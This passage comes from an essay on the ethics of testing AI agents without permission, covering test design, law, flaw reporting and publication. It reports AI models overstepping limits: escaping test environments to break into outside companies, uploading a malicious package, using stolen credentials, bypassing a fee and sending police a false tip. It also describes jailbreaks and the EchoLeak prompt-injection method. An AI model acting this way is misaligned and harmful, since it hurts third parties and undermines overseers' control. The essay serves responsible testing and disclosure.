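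The public also has few other ways to find out how these products behave. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents in their index had their own system card, the document in which a developer describes a product's safety testing. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

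Outsiders are especially useful for comparing products, because companies are unlikely to publish fair comparisons with their rivals. The Media Ecosystem Observatory got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model about 2% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 62% of the time. The shoe shop and its customers would both want to know that before the shop chooses a model.

But not every flaw is a matter of public interest, and outsiders often get only a shallow view of a system. Brundage and colleagues call assessments based on public products valuable but insufficient. Mindgard showed how Doctronic's public chatbot behaved but could only guess about the one people were worried about, which renewed prescriptions in Utah.

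### Customers who never agreed

An operator can tell a tester to stop, but its customers usually don't know that a test is happening. A tester doesn't gain the right to read a customer's order just because the customer never agreed to the flaw either, or because a criminal would have found it eventually, as testers sometimes argue. Even if both points are true, reading the order would add a second risk to the one the operator created.

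For this reason it seems wrong to treat the loss of customers' privacy as just another harm to weigh against the public benefit. An operator profits from offering an agent to the public and can absorb the few dollars a test costs. A customer whose address the tester sees gains nothing, except perhaps a later fix. A tester may still see private data by accident, or see a single record before realizing what the agent will reveal. Deliberately collecting more is much harder to justify. The Dutch court made much the same distinction when it fined Krol for opening more files than he needed.

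### The comparison with housing testers

Testers who pose as customers often compare themselves to civil-rights testers. For decades, American groups have sent Black and white testers to ask about the same apartment and compared the answers. The testers lie about wanting a home and take up landlords' time, but most people accept this because individual applicants would otherwise find discrimination almost impossible to see. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over a false answer even though she had never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to lie to "any person" about vacancies on racial grounds.

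The comparison works well for a campaigner who sends the refund agent the same complaint in good and in poor English. It works fairly well for CCDH's invented 13-year-olds, who asked what a real 13-year-old might ask. They pushed a little harder when they said a forbidden answer was "for a presentation", but real teenagers do that too. The judge in *Sandvig* took a similar view of fake accounts on job sites.

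The comparison with housing testers doesn't work for a jailbreak. A housing tester watches how the landlord normally behaves and doesn't persuade the landlord to discriminate. Mindgard persuaded a chatbot to accept invented medical news, which few honest patients would do. Such a test can be worthwhile because dishonest users exist, but it needs a different defense, and a stronger one if the flaw mostly hurts the person who exploits it. Housing testers also have the support of a statute, while no similar US law gives people a general right to truthful answers from a chatbot.

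### Whether invited testing would have been enough

The case for testing an agent without permission is weak if invited testers would have found the same flaw. Invited testers seem unlikely to have found the teddy bear's flaw, because OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks, contests use simulated agents, and evaluators embedded at a developer have little reason to test a toy.

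Doctronic's case is different because its founders said that they already ran adversarial tests and that everyone in the field knew about this kind of manipulation. If so, Mindgard told the founders nothing new, but it still informed patients, who can't use a company's private knowledge of a flaw when deciding whether to trust its chatbot. Eurostar had a disclosure policy, so the testers could report through a channel the company provided, but the process worked badly.

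Invited testing is a better substitute when the flaw is technical and the company pays for reports. Microsoft, for example, already had a bounty for Copilot when outsiders reported EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract a company's data with a single email. Someone who suspects a similar flaw in a Microsoft product should have a very good reason for working outside the program.

### What moves the balance

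A dangerous flaw is more valuable to find, but triggering it on a live system may cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. An error that affects every customer also deserves more attention than one that appears only when a user persistently lies to the agent. A test is easier to justify if the tester can undo its effects, and harder to justify if the tester could learn the same thing from a copy of the system.

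Asking the operator first is usually right, but it can spoil some tests. A landlord who knows that testers are coming will behave well, and a company could adjust its chatbot before a journalist questions it. A warning rarely spoils a security test, because the operator can't hide a flaw for long without fixing it, and the tester should want the flaw fixed.

The table applies these factors to two invented products, a pharmacy's chatbot that answers questions about doses and the shoe shop's refund agent.

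| Factor | Pharmacy chatbot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A wrong dose could injure someone | A late refund costs the shop money; a leaked order could endanger a customer |
| Reach | Anyone who asks about a dose | Mainly the shop, or every customer if orders leak |
| Undoing the test | Nothing to undo if nobody acts on the answer | The tester can return money, but can't make an address private again |
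| Using a copy | Of limited use, since the pharmacy's instructions are hidden | Shows whether the model gives way, not whether the shop's software would pay |
| Asking first | Might change the answers | Costs the test little |

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gets 2,000 questions about doses a month and answers 1% of them, or 20, dangerously. A journalist who asks 300 ordinary questions has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, and at Irarrázaval's rate the questions would cost the pharmacy about $25. If the story got the flaw fixed three months sooner, it would prevent about 60 dangerous answers. These figures are invented, and the journalist wouldn't know the error rate in advance. But even a one in ten chance of such a flaw would justify using $25 and some staff time. The test involves no customers, so the journalist should go ahead, and should probably not announce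 the test first.

The case for asking the pharmacy's chatbot 300 ordinary questions is strong, but it doesn't justify every other test. Trying to extract the system prompt or make the chatbot write malware would reveal little about the doses patients get.

The refund agent is a harder case, even though the stakes look lower. The public gains little from learning that a shoe shop sometimes pays late refunds. The shop bears the loss, so it has its own reasons to agree to a test and can fairly expect to be asked. If it never replies, a few messages from the tester's own account do little harm, as long as the tester cancels any refund before it is paid.

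A tester who stops there also learns less. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle pointed out that a chatbot can say it will change a prescription without being able to do so, and the same is true of refunds. The tester can report that the agent agreed to pay, but not whether the shop's software would have let it. Finding that out requires letting a payment go through, and only the shop can agree to that. An uninvited test therefore shows what an agent will say better than what it can do, and what it can do matters more when the agent moves money.

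Testing a bank's agent can bring more public benefit, but it can also do more harm. If a stranger's email could make the agent transfer a customer's savings, the public would badly need to know, but nobody should try this on someone else's account. A tester who owns both the sending and receiving accounts has a better case, but should still write to the bank first. If the bank ignores the warning, a banking regulator may take more interest.

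### Protecting testers by law

Even a tester who weighs the benefits and harms carefully can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to change that by extending the safe harbor in a proposed law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, from research on social media to research on generative AI. They also wanted a Defense Department bug bounty for AI models, which covered only security flaws, to cover unsafe behavior as well. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required them to.

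Congress could limit criminal charges and bind companies that have promised nothing, which no company's promise can do. But Klyman and colleagues had large platforms in mind, such as Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI's API. Their plan might protect someone who jailbroke GPT through the API but not someone who tested the shoe shop's agent. The bounty would help even less with the shop, because it covers models that the Defense Department uses.

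None of the ten state AI bills reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) creates an offense for researchers or gives them a safe harbor. The bills come from seven states, and four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review covers people who use AI models to test other systems, not people who test agents, but a tester who uses a model to write or send prompts to an agent is doing both.

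Disclose.io is concerned that developers with a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks will have one more reason to refuse security requests. It labels this an inference, and the bills concern catastrophes, with thresholds of 25 deaths or more. But a developer's filter has to act before the scale of any harm is known, so it may well block ordinary research. Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording, under which a cyberattack has to involve access without authorization or beyond it. That would exclude authorized tests from the definition, but it wouldn't help uninvited testers, who have no authorization.

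The usual objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim its protection. Klyman and colleagues reply that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules, like those Longpre has proposed. The Uber hackers would have broken those rules whatever they called themselves, because they took millions of people's data and demanded money. Criminals can already claim to be researchers without such a law.

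But Klyman and colleagues overstate their case when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". The people who withdrew nearly $3 million from Kraken worked for a real security company. A safe harbor would probably also attract more beginners, most of them honest but some careless. If the safe harbor shielded them from every claim, a customer they harmed might have nobody to sue except the operator.

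Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors that depend on good practice and avoid "a liability gap" of this kind. For tests of agents, Congress could bar criminal charges and operators' lawsuits over access alone, but still let other people sue testers who harm them. The journalist with 300 questions about doses would then face little legal risk. In an American version of Lotte's case, the shop could not sue her over the made-up returns policy, but the stranger whose name and address she saw still could sue over that exposure.

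## Designing a test that spares other people

Lotte saw a stranger's name and address because she asked the refund agent for a stranger's order. She could have proved the same flaw without exposing anyone else's address by asking for an order she had placed herself from a second account. Testers can avoid much of the harm to other people by making choices like this before they send the first message.

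### Keeping strangers out of the test

If a copy of the agent exists, the tester should test that first. An outsider can't copy the shoe shop's agent exactly, but can build something similar from the same model, an invented refund policy and tools that record the model's tool calls without carrying them out. Some platforms that businesses use to build agents offer trial accounts, which make the tester the operator. The developer's terms still apply. A copy will show which approaches are hopeless, so the tester can leave them out of the live test.

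Tests on the live agent should use only accounts and data that belong to the tester or to someone who has agreed to the test. Testers can plant a marker, a harmless phrase that is very unlikely to appear by chance, instead of looking for a real secret. For example, a tester could write "copper heron 4471" in the gift message of their own order. If the agent shows that phrase to a different account, it has leaked an order, but the phrase itself is of no use to a thief.

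Testers should also choose actions they can undo. They can usually cancel an order, but they can't recall an email the agent has sent to a courier. To find out whether the agent will send an email it shouldn't, a tester can have it write to the tester's own address.

A tester can find out whether an agent's memory carries over from one customer to the next by storing a made-up favorite color, rather than a false returns policy, and looking for it from another account. Afterwards, the tester should ask the agent to delete it, check in a new chat that it is gone, and tell the shop about anything they can't remove.

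Limiting how many messages the tester sends, and how fast, protects the shop's budget and keeps the agent available to customers. If a script sends the messages, the limit should be built into it, because a script left running overnight can send thousands. The tester should also set a spending limit, since a single message can make an agent call its tools many times. They should stop if the agent's replies slow down.

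If a stranger's data appears despite all this, the tester should stop immediately. They should note the time, the message that produced the data and the kind of data, without copying the data. They shouldn't send the message again to see whether it still works. The shop can look up the exchange in its own logs.

The tester's log should include the time of each message, the account, the exact words, the reply and anything the agent did, but leave out strangers' data. With that log, the shop can tell the tester's messages from a thief's, and the tester can show what they didn't do.

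The tester should also write down the plan before starting. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advises companies that test AI with reduced safeguards to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. Cohen and his colleagues think such a record can be an effective defense against an accusation of recklessness. One page would probably be enough for one person testing through a chat window. But the tester has to follow the plan, because a list of ignored precautions would help the accuser.

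### Two accounts and two $5 orders

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the shoe shop's agent will pay a refund after the 30-day limit, and whether it will show one customer another customer's order. (All the figures in this example are invented, except the cost per message.)

The tester buys a $5 pair of laces with their own account. A friend who has agreed to the test buys another pair and puts the marker phrase in the gift message. The tester could open a second account instead, if the shop's terms allow it. But if both accounts had the same name and address, the shop could say that the agent had correctly recognized that both belonged to one customer.

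After 31 days, the tester asks for a refund on the first pair, starting a new chat for each try. As soon as the agent agrees, they stop and cancel the refund. If the refund goes through before they can cancel it, they owe the shop $5. Refunding more than the customer had paid would be a much worse flaw, and the tester should report it at once.

For the second question, the tester asks for the friend's order by its exact number, because guessing numbers could bring up a stranger's order. If the marker phrase appears, the tester has proved the leak and stops.

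The tester allows up to 29 tries for each question, or 58 chats in total, and sends no more than ten a day, so the test takes at most six days. Fernando Irarrázaval paid roughly 8 cents per attempt, and at that rate the shop's model fees would come to just under $5. Staff time could easily cost more. If the agent passed one chat in five to a person, who spent five minutes on each, the test would take about an hour of staff time. The tester can avoid most of that by closing the chat as soon as the agent offers to fetch a person.

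### How many tries are enough

The 29 tries come from a short calculation. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it doesn't fail in *n* tries is (1−*p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs that number to be no more than 0.05. Solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p), rounded up

For a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29. The table uses the example's cost assumptions to show how quickly the burden grows as failures become rarer.

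| Failure rate | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Model fees | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $0.40 | 5 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | $2.40 | 29 minutes |
| 2% | 149 | $12 | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | $25 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $250 | 50 hours |

The formula assumes that the tries are independent. They aren't if the agent remembers earlier chats or the shop's software starts to block the account. They also aren't if the software stores its answer to a repeated message, in which case 29 identical messages reveal no more than one. The result applies only to the approach the tester tried, and a cleverer story might work more often.

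After 29 refusals, the tester can report that a failure rate of 10% or more is unlikely for that approach, but not that the agent is safe.

Finding a failure usually takes fewer tries than ruling one out. If the agent fails 10% of the time, a tester who stops at the first failure will send about ten messages on average. One failure proves the flaw exists but gives little information about how common it is. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 tries. An uninvited tester should normally leave that estimate to the shop, which can run the tries on a private copy without involving its customers or support staff.

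A journalist has a better reason to measure the rate, because a pharmacy chatbot that gave a dangerous answer once is a very different story from one that gives a dangerous answer to one question in every hundred. The figure of 300 ordinary questions about doses comes from the 1% row of the table. At the shoe shop, a failure as rare as one in a thousand would matter only if it leaked addresses, and the shop should test for that on its own copy.

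### Why a public page is riskier than a private chat

Text typed into a private chat normally reaches only the agent the tester is using, but instructions on a public web page can reach any agent that visits, including shopping assistants, search tools and programs that copy pages for later use. The tester can't tell which agents will read the page or what their users have connected to them. Deleting the page may not end the test, because other companies may have saved copies.

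An accident in 2026 shows how quickly a test can harm outsiders, although it involved a software package rather than a prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry after wrongly concluding that the registry was part of a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages, which Claude hadn't known existed. The package captured the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its systems.

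A tester can study indirect injection without publishing anything. They can put the instructions in a file and upload it to their own chat, or email it to an inbox that only their own agent reads. They should still consider who else might open the file. If the shop's staff use another agent to summarize uploaded warranty documents, that agent will read the instructions too. The instructions should therefore ask for something harmless, such as adding a marker word to the reply.

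If an agent reads only public pages, the tester can put the test page at an address nobody is likely to guess, ask search engines not to list it, and take it down the same day. A visible note should explain to human visitors what the page is for. These steps make accidental readers less likely but don't rule them out.

### Tests that reached outside companies

The malicious package came to light in the same month that two AI companies disclosed they had lost control of tests. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards off, in a closed environment with one link to the outside. On July 9, according to Cohen and colleagues, the models found a flaw in that link and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and counted about 17,000 actions. On July 21,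 OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations across six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, an invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

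Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so watching a few dozen runs would almost certainly have revealed nothing. Even the first full search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which was possible only because it had kept the records, and found nothing else as serious.

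Anthropic thinks instructions that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet, but that may be too optimistic. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the target was real and didn't stop. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in.

A tester who uses their own agent to send prompts should therefore enforce the limits with ordinary software. For the shoe shop, a program could let the agent open only the shop's chat window. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more elaborate safeguard, a filter that looks for attempts to escape a test. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

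The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its hacking tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

Both companies were delayed as well as embarrassed. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began its search. It later paused some AI training and reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

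### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A test can affect strangers even if it involves no hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, during a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 got data from a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

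In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains. On July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip. In the tip, the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't include a description.

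Police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In response to this and the other cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

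Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, but Anthropic had done nothing to keep the impact small. If the website hadn't treated the message as spam, detectives might have spent time on it, and a family might have heard that there was a new witness.

The instructions failed because they listed what was forbidden, and nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do on a random web page. A list of what is allowed is much safer. The long delay also shows that a log helps protect people only once someone reads it. A tester running a script should read the log after every session, while there is still time to apologize or undo something the agent did.

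### The Linux patch study

A tester who avoids accidents must still consider whether it is acceptable to deliberately experiment on people who haven't agreed. The best-known argument about this in software concerns Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Maintainers, who are volunteers and company engineers, review every proposed change to it.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent the Linux maintainers a handful of changes under false names. Some contained deliberate flaws to test whether reviewers would catch them. None of the flawed changes got into Linux. The researchers hadn't asked their university's ethics board beforehand because they didn't think they were doing research on people. When they asked later, the board agreed.

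The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021, the same research group sent a new batch of poor changes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrongly suspected that the batch was part of the experiment and banned contributions from the university. Developers then rechecked 435 earlier changes from people at Minnesota. Most were fine, but 39 still needed fixing. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

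The researchers explained in their apology that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. That is a real problem, but they could have asked a few of the project's leaders without telling the reviewers. Companies do much the same when they hire people to send fake phishing emails to their staff.

Lying to the shoe shop's agent is less serious than lying to a maintainer, since no person is deceived in the chat itself. That changes if the agent passes the story to a support worker, which is another reason to end the chat before then. If the shop discovers strange chats from an unknown tester, it may also have to recheck every refund it paid that month, a smaller version of the Linux cleanup. A tester who hands over a full log can save the shop most of that work.

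### What an ethics board would ask

US universities have ethics boards that review research on people. Under federal rules, that generally means research in which someone gathers information about a living person by interacting with them or by using their identifiable private information. A board might decide that testing a refund agent doesn't qualify, as Minnesota's board did with the Linux study, but the test could still harm people.

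A board that did review the test would want to know who might be affected without having agreed, what could happen to them, and how the tester would store and delete any personal data. The federal rules let it waive consent only under certain conditions. The main ones are:

- The research poses no more than minimal risk to the people involved.
- The researcher couldn't practicably do it without the waiver.
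- The waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researcher tells people about it afterwards.

The $5 test would probably meet the conditions. Its main effect on people who haven't agreed to it is at most an hour of support work, and the tester can tell the shop afterwards. Lotte's request for a stranger's order would fail the second condition, because she could have answered the same question by asking for a friend's order with the friend's consent.

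Journalists, campaigners and hobbyists usually have no review board. They can still show the plan to someone who has no stake in the result and ask them to look for anyone the test might affect. They need to do this before sending the first message, while they can still change the plan.

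## Reporting a flaw and deciding what to publish

Suppose the tester with the two $5 orders asks the shoe shop's agent for the friend's order, and on the seventh try the agent shows the marker phrase. The tester stops, with proof of a leak and a log of how it happened. The tester should tell the shop first, but other companies may need to know too.

### Who needs to know

A report should go first to whoever can fix the flaw, and who that is depends on which part of the agent failed. The findings in the table are invented.

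| Finding | Tell first | Who else may need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent agrees to a late refund | The shop | Usually nobody |
| The agent shows one customer another's order | The shop, whose order tool should check who is asking | The tool's maker, if the shop bought it ready-made |
| The agent writes malware | The developer, whose safeguard failed | The shop, which may want to restrict the agent in the meantime |
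| Hidden text in an uploaded file takes over the agent | The shop, which can limit the agent's tools | The developer, and companies with similar agents |

Testers often can't see which part of an agent failed. If they have built a copy on the same model, they can try the same approach there. If the copy fails too, despite having different instructions, the weakness is probably in the model, and other companies' agents may share it. Each attempt to confirm this on another shop's agent would be another uninvited test. The tester can instead tell the model's developer what they suspect and let it check.

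*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Many of the researchers interviewed for the paper didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, so a tester who fears a lawsuit has few options. A tester who reports a flaw to several companies should tell each one who else has the report, so that none of them publishes before the others are ready.

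### What a report should contain

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 researchers, proposed a standard process for reporting AI flaws. According to Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the report form asks for the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's output, the report should also state how often it appears. The proposal includes a checklist for testers, and Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists its main rules as doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly.

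Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model's version, how the person reached it (a website, an API or another company's product) and the person's location, since laws vary by place. Most forms only have a field for the model's name. The shoe shop's tester can't see the version, so the best substitute is the exact time, which the shop can use to look up what was running.

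The tester's report might look like this:

| Item | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent on the shop's website, signed in as a customer; model unknown |
| Time | December 1, 2026, 14:10 to 14:55 UTC |
| Settings | Typed by hand in English; a new chat for each try |
| Flaw | The agent showed an order from another account |
| Steps | Exact messages in the attached log |
| Result | Six refusals, then one success, after which the tester stopped |
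| Harm shown | One order, placed by a friend who had agreed to the test |
| Not shown | Whether the agent would reveal an order to someone who didn't have its number |
| Policy broken | The shop's promise that only customers can see their own orders |
| Publication | Nothing published; the tester plans to publish on March 1, 2027 |

The result is a count of tries. A first success on the seventh try is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any true success rate from about 0.4% to 46%, so reporting it as 14% would suggest more precision than the test supports. The number of tries also matters when the shop checks its fix. If the true rate is 10%, a fix that did nothing would still pass ten tries in a row about 35% of the time.

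Because of the "not shown" line, the shop can't accuse the tester of exaggerating, and a journalist who later sees the report is less likely to write that anyone could read every order. The report includes the line about publication because recipients use it to decide what to handle first, although only two of the 12 systems in the survey, CERT's and Google's, include a question about it.

A report should never include a stranger's data. It should also never include sexual material involving children, whether real or AI-generated, because possessing it or submitting it as evidence may be a crime. A tester who finds such material should contact the authorities that handle it.

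### Whether a coordination center exists

The 2025 proposal also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports, pass them to every affected company and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. Nothing yet does all of this. The closest is FLARE-AI, a free website that several of the same researchers launched in July 2026.

The FLARE-AI site first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site directs the tester to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise the tester fills in six to 30 fields, and the site produces a standard file and suggests who should get it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting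 one flaw to a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more. But at launch the site was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. A tester should download the file and send it directly to anyone the site can't reach.

One of its routes leads to the CERT Coordination Center, which was set up after the Morris worm. Its staff review a report, contact the affected companies if they think the report warrants it, and can give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT has therefore done part of the proposed center's job for decades, though it can't make a company fix a flaw.

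*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a body that would grade jailbreaks on one published scale, notify every affected developer and government agency at the same time, pay the finder from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how long each company takes to fix things. Publishing those times might do the most good, because companies currently face little embarrassment for being slow.

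### When the company calls it intended, or never answers

A company that calls a behavior intended is sometimes right. Anthropic treats techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt as out of scope for its work on jailbreaks, and publishes those prompts itself. A tester who extracts one has found nothing to fix. (The shoe shop may feel differently about its own.)

At other times, "intended" means that nobody plans to fix the behavior. The tester can ask the company to confirm its answer in writing, and can compare that answer with the company's promises to customers. If the shop's privacy policy says that each customer's orders are visible only to that customer, the leak can't be intended. If the company stands by its answer, the tester has a good case for describing the behavior publicly, because the company can hardly ask for secrecy about something it considers normal. The tester should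 still leave out anything that would help someone hurt others.

If nobody replies, the report may have gone to the wrong inbox, as seems to have happened when Doctronic's support desk closed Mindgard's reports. The tester should try again through a different channel and ask for a reply by a specific date. Two weeks seems fair for a flaw that isn't actively hurting people. After that, they can take it to the CERT Coordination Center, to the developer if the shop is the one not replying, or to a regulator if customers are in danger. If the shop has no process for handling reports, it may help to send it *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and foreign partners.

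### EchoLeak from discovery to publication

The best-documented case of an agent flaw going from report to publication is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot for work software. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the startup Aim Security, said Aim had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to look for a flaw like this (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

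An attacker sent an employee an email worded like ordinary instructions to its recipient, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter didn't catch it. The employee didn't have to open it. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's documents and followed the instructions in it. Copilot put sensitive data into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, adds that Aim knew of no setting available to the company's administrators that would have prevented this.

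Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft's security team in January 2025. Gruss said it took time to find the right people at Microsoft and explain a kind of flaw they hadn't seen before. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim waited for the patch and published its findings on June 11. Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" but praised Microsoft's attitude.

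Microsoft thanked Aim and said that no customers had been affected and that none needed to act, because it had fixed the flaw on its own servers. It registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it 9.3 out of 10. The US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5 on the same scale, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Severity scores evidently depend on judgment, even in ordinary software security after decades of practice. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that the catalog entry has a dash where the version number should be. Microsoft can change an online service at any time, so there may be no version for a customer to check.

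Aim then published nearly everything, including the wording of its instructions and the addresses that carried the data out. By then the details were of little use against Copilot, but they could still be useful against other products. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Gruss hoped that publication would make other vendors "wake up", though Aim also sold protection against such attacks and so gained from the alarm. That month, researchers reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

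### A jailbreak report that got an automated reply

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper told Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He emailed the address that the company's bounty page gives for problems with its models and attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Nobody graded the jailbreak, gave it an identifier or told him of a fix.

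This jailbreak appeared at least as dangerous as EchoLeak. But EchoLeak exposed the data of Microsoft's paying customers and crossed a boundary between outsiders and employees that security teams already knew how to defend. A jailbreak mostly endangers people with no relationship to the developer, and several developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that a company may avoid acknowledging a report because the record could help someone sue it later. They point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill that would have limited developers' liability. The testimony shows that a developer worries about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that any developer ignored a report because of them, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

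A tester with contacts at a developer may still have little say in how it handles a flaw. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the big developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws.

### When to publish, and how much

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, made the 90-day deadline famous. It publishes a flaw after 90 days if the company hasn't fixed it. If the company fixes it in time, the team normally waits 30 days after the fix so that people can install the update. The CERT Coordination Center's standard period is 45 days. The argument for a deadline is that without one, a company has little reason to hurry, and criminals may find the flaw before it is fixed.

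A 90-day deadline for EchoLeak would have expired in April 2025, when Microsoft's first fix was still incomplete. Aim's decision to wait looks right in hindsight. Customers spent five months exposed to a flaw they didn't know about, but if they had been warned, their only defense would have been to stop using Copilot. The warning would also have given attackers a strong hint.

Deciding what to publish is harder with agents for two reasons. Many injection flaws, like the one Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft, have no complete fix, so waiting for one could mean never publishing. And a flaw that carries over to other models also affects companies that may not know about it.

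| Approach | If no complete fix exists | If other models share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything after a set period | Ends the delay, but attackers get a method that still works | Gives time to the companies the tester told, and none to the others |
| Publish the results but not the attack text | Lets users judge the risk without giving attackers the wording | Protects slow companies, though their engineers need the text privately to test their own systems |
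| Publish everything at once | Makes sense if criminals already use the flaw and users can protect themselves | Reaches every company on the same day, along with every attacker |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports results that are useful without any attack text. It ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it found one for under $300 each. Companies can use these numbers to choose a model. Attackers can also use them to decide which model to try first, but they could find that out fairly cheaply on their own.

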